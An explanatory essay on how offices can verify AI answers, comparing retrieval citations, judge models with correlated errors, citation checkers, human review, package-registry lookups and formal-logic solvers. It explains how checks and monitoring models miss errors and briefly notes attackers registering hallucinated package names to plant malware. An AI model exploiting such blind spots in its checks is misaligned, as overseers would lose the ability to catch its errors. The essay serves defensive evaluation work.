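A bank or benefits office that can't rely on a model's explanations of its answers has to check the answers some other way. It can make the model answer from retrieved documents, have a second model or a person review the answer, or test parts of it with ordinary code. These checks miss different errors, and some cost far more than others.

### Answers with sources attached

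Legal research tools with retrieval answer questions and link to the cases and statutes they found. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three such products on 202 questions about American law in the spring of 2024. They registered the questions publicly before the test, so they couldn't pick only the ones the products got wrong, and they graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or cited nothing for its main points.

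| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The version published in 2025 gives the same range of 17% to 33%. Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI by that measure only because it left most questions without a complete answer. It could search only articles by its publisher's own lawyers, so it often had little material to answer from.

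Lexis had advertised its linked citations as free of hallucinations, which was true in the narrow sense that the cited cases existed. When asked for notable opinions written by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI returned *Luther v. Locke*. That case is real, but another judge wrote the opinion. The search had probably matched the word "judge" and a plaintiff named William Luther.

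A false claim can come with a real citation. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court had decided. It also presented a company's announcement about players' rights in the game *Second Life* as a court's ruling. Lexis+ AI described a rule on car searches as good law and cited the decision that had overturned it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim is reliable only if its source supports it for the right place, date and type of court. Even when a tool links to the case, someone has to read it to check this.

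Better searching would fix only some of these errors. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw's tool, where faulty reasoning contributed to 61%. The model often had a relevant document and misread it.

An apparent safeguard in Westlaw's tool may have made its errors harder to check. The tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after the model has written the text and leaves out cases that Westlaw has marked as overruled. If so, users can't see the sources of the claims most likely to be false.

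All three products have changed since 2024, and beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution in applying the study today. It also describes *U.S. v. Farris*, in which an appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared, apparently after August 2025, with Westlaw's newer CoCounsel tool. One brief isn't enough to estimate the tool's error rate.

A newer study, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), does give rates, but for systems that researchers built themselves. It combined two search methods with four models and tested them on the GDPR and a national civil code. An answer failed if even one of its claims lacked support. With GPT-5 and a keyword search, 20.1% of answers on the GDPR and 8.3% of those on the civil code failed. On questions that a legal expert had written separately, the rates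 were 22.5% and 33.8%. GPT-4 with a search that matches meaning failed on only 4.2% and 8.5% of the expert's questions, so a newer model doesn't guarantee fewer failed answers.

These rates are rough. The paper also reports a stricter count, which should include only claims that the evidence contradicts. For GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, the stricter count is 16.6%, double the broader one, so the two can't be measuring the same thing.

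Some of the expert's questions also contained false assumptions. One such benchmark question asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, although the GDPR has no such requirement. With keyword search, GPT-5 made at least one unsupported claim in about three in ten of its answers to the expert's questions with false assumptions. An official could easily ask a question like that about benefit rules.

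### A second model as judge

Many developers use a second model to grade or approve the first model's answers. This works badly if both models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would pick the same one a third of the time by chance. They did so 60% of the time. In another set of 349 models, tested mostly on questions with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

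Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but choosing a judge from another company doesn't solve the problem, because more accurate models shared more errors even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement comes from flawed questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same answer that was marked wrong. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was right. Flawed questions explain near-unanimous errors better than they explain an average agreement of 60% over thousands of questions.

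Suppose a judge model would itself fail half of the questions that the first model got wrong. If it would pick the same wrong option on 60% of those, it will approve 30% of the first model's errors. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason. Judges also underrated more accurate models, because they marked down correct answers to questions they would have got wrong.

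Now take two checks that each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If their misses have a correlation of ρ, the figure is

P(both miss) = 0.1 × 0.1 + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

| Correlation ρ | Errors that pass both checks, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 0.8 | 82 |
| 1 | 100 |

One check lets 100 errors through, and at a correlation (ρ) of 0.8 the second catches only 18 of them. The 60% from multiple-choice tests can't be used as ρ, because it covers only cases where both models were wrong. An office has to measure ρ by planting errors and recording which ones each check misses.

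Two people may check each other better than two models do, because their errors are less alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Shared errors can also affect the same person at more than one organisation. If one bank's model wrongly refuses an applicant, a different model at another bank may do the same. For this reason, Hacker and colleagues count correlated failures of several models as a systemic risk.

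### A second model with a library

A judge that can look things up depends less on what it has stored. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, built a test of this from real appeal briefs filed before ChatGPT existed. They planted invented cases, mismatched case names, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misstated rulings, and added some misstatements that language models had produced. The table converts their results into errors found and false alarms raised per 100 errors in the test.

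| Checker | Errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 58 | about 100 |
| GPT-5 with search | 84 | about 120 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and search | 63 | about 20 |

Search helped GPT-5 find many more errors. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for running Claude as an agent, missed more errors but wasted far less of a reviewer's time on false alarms. False alarms would be a bigger problem in a real office, because errors would be rarer there than in the test, where half of the excerpts from briefs had a planted error. If errors were ten times rarer and GPT-5 flagged sound citations at the same rate, it would raise roughly 14 false alarms for each error it found.

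GPT-5 with search found 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the misstated rulings, but only 53% of the wrong page numbers. Free databases often lack the official page numbers, which explains part of the trouble every model had with them. Gaps in the database also cause false alarms. The test included 132 correct citations that returned no match in CourtListener, a free collection of American court opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as hallucinations, and GPT-5 flagged 25%.

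For three kinds of error, more than a third of GPT-5's misses happened because it used up its 30 allotted steps before reaching the error. The checkers also found more than ten mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs.

### A person who reads the answer

People who see a wrong answer from an AI system tend to do worse than they would have done without it. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave ChatGPT's advice on six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, received sound advice on every case, and the others received advice with planted errors in three cases. The average diagnostic score was 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. The trial had no group without AI advice, so part of the gap may be due to sound advice helping the first group rather than errors harming the second.

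A slightly older experiment includes that comparison. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians short descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure. Without a model's advice, the clinicians made the right diagnosis 73% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered this by 11 percentage points, and adding marked-up X-rays to explain the advice recovered hardly any of the loss. Both experiments used written cases, and a doctor who can examine the patient might be harder to mislead.

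South Africa's draft AI policy failed on a much easier check than the clinicians' task of weighing evidence. According to ITWeb, the government withdrew the draft after unverifiable AI-generated references were found in it. Anyone can search for a title in about a minute, but whoever reviewed the draft before its release either didn't search or didn't act on the result. The failure is therefore better evidence of whether anyone had the job of looking up the references than of people's ability to judge a policy.

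The ITWeb article reports a talk by Willy Seyama, who has an interest in the problem because he is developing software that checks documents. Some of his advice is sound, such as checking citations against several credible sources. He also suggests sticking to one model and having it challenge its own output. That is weak protection against an invented reference, because the model may confirm it, as ChatGPT did when Steven Schwartz asked whether the Varghese case was real.

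Lawyers still fail to check the output of professional tools. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which the author of several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. A rule that a person must approve each document doesn't help if that person approves it unread. A better rule gives the reviewer a specific task that leaves a record, such as entering the page where each cited case supports the claim.

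### Looking up a name

Ordinary code is much better than people at dull lookups. Software developers need these lookups because models recommend packages that don't exist. Packages are ready-made pieces of code that programmers download from public registries. An attacker can register an invented package name, upload malicious code under it and wait for a model to recommend it.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) asked five models almost 40,000 programming questions each. He posted the study in May and corrected its figures in November.

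| Model | Invented packages, as a share of all packages mentioned | Answers with at least one invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate in the first column and the lowest in the second, mainly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the questions. All five models invented the same 104 package names. A second model would be a poor check on these because it might well suggest the same package itself. A registry lookup would have rejected every one.

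But a lookup shows only that a package exists. Of the 2,282 invented names, 25 were registered within about six months and would now pass the check. At least one of those packages contained malware, which the registry later removed. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware in the past. A lookup also accepts a real, harmless package that does the wrong job.

Lookups can also raise false alarms. Churilov's earlier versions compared names with old package lists, and about a fifth of the supposed hallucinations were mistakes in the check. Some packages were newer than the lists. In other cases the model had written correct code, but the package's name in code differed from its name in the registry.

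A company can protect itself further by allowing only packages that its security staff have approved. This blocks newly registered malware and most wrong choices, but also good packages that no one has reviewed yet.

### Turning a policy into logic

Some checkers go beyond lookups and test whether an answer follows from a set of rules. Amazon Web Services sells one called Automated Reasoning checks. A language model first translates a written policy into formal rules, which staff can review. When a chatbot later answers a question, a model translates the question and answer into the same terms. A solver, a program that works through logical formulas, then looks for a way in which the rules and facts could be true and the answer false. If R stands for the rules, F for the facts and A for the answer, the solver tests

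R and F and not A

The solver accepts an answer as proven if no possible case fits the rule and the facts but makes the answer false. Suppose a single adult qualifies if monthly pay is below €1,600, and Marta Lind is a single adult who earns €1,240 a month. No possible case fits that rule and those facts but leaves her unqualified, so the solver accepts the answer that she qualifies.

The proof covers only the formulas, which a language model wrote. If the model turned "below €1,600" into "€1,600 or less", the solver would approve the supplement for everyone who earns exactly €1,600. If the model left out the higher limits for households with children, the solver would prove that every parent who earns more than €1,600 is ineligible. Nested exceptions are an obvious place for such errors, given how Claude Opus 4.6 handled them in the spacecraft regulations.

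Staff can catch many mistakes in the rules, because they only have to review each version once and can test it on settled claims. But a model has to translate the facts again for each question. If it misreads "Gross pay 1,240.00 2,480.00" as a monthly pay of €2,480, the solver will reason correctly from the wrong figure and conclude that Lind earns too much.

### Does checking use up the time saved?

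Magesh and colleagues describe a dilemma for lawyers, who must either verify every proposition and citation, losing much of the time the tool was supposed to save, or neglect their professional duties. The test by Das and colleagues shows how tedious full verification can be. GPT-5 with keyword search made about 2,670 claims in 149 answers on the GDPR, and 51 of them lacked support. A reviewer would have to check about 52 claims to find each unsupported one, which would take an hour and three quarters at two minutes a claim.

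Whether a tool still saves time depends on a simple sum:

time saved = time to do the job by hand − (time to get the draft + time to check it + share of drafts with errors × time to fix one)

Suppose a legal memo takes five hours to write by hand. A model drafts it in ten minutes with 20 citations, and a lawyer spends nine minutes per citation confirming that the case supports the point, or three hours in all. If a third of drafts need an hour of repairs, that adds 20 minutes on average, so the memo takes three and a half hours and the tool saves an hour and a half. If the draft has 30 citations, checking takes four and a half hours, which brings the total to five hours and eliminates the saving.

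Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting tasks to successive versions of ChatGPT and found that newer versions put more citations in each document. Newer versions also cited lesser-known cases than the oldest versions did, and those cases are harder to verify. The share of invented citations fell from around 25% with early versions to 1.2% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1.

The lawyer could spend one minute per citation confirming only that the case exists, which would cut the time for the 20-citation memo from five hours to 50 minutes. This check would catch an invented case like *Varghese*, but not a real one like *Robers*, cited for the opposite of what the court decided. The objection is therefore right about reading cases. A careful lawyer reads them anyway, so a tool can save time on searching and drafting but very little on reading.

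People who do the whole job by hand also make mistakes. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) put 200 questions on American law to four AI products and a group of lawyers. Alexi, which makes one of the products, reports that its product was 80% accurate and the lawyers were 71% accurate. So a check can miss some errors and still leave the work more accurate than if it were done by hand. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders didn't take part, so the test can't show whether Westlaw's or Lexis's tools have improved.

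Automatic checks save staff time but add delay and false alarms. GPT-5 with search took an average of 15.3 steps to check each short excerpt. At that rate, the longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected, with more than 1,000 citations, would take well over 4,000 steps. In the invented benefits office, the 380 false alarms in an ordinary month take up about 127 hours of officials' time, and 380 people who qualify wait longer for their money. A tool that often declines to answer also takes up people's time. Ask Practical Law AI left 62% of the questions for the lawyer to research in the usual way.

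Registry lookups take far less work than checking legal citations. Churilov's program checked 2,464 package names with two methods in 81 minutes, without anyone having to read anything. A lawyer who spent nine minutes on each citation would need about 370 hours to check that many against the text of the cases.

Checking an answer takes much less effort than producing it when someone can test the answer without repeating the work. Finding the one clause in a 90-page lease that allows a rent increase takes a long search, but reading it takes a minute once a model has quoted it. The same applies to copying figures from payslips, adding up a household's income and finding a case on a given point, provided the official or lawyer reads the line or the ruling and doesn't just confirm that it exists.

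Checking an answer for omissions saves little work. A reviewer can confirm every sentence in a summary of a lease and still not know that it omits a clause on eviction. She has to read the lease to find out. The same applies to a memo that omits the strongest case for the other side.
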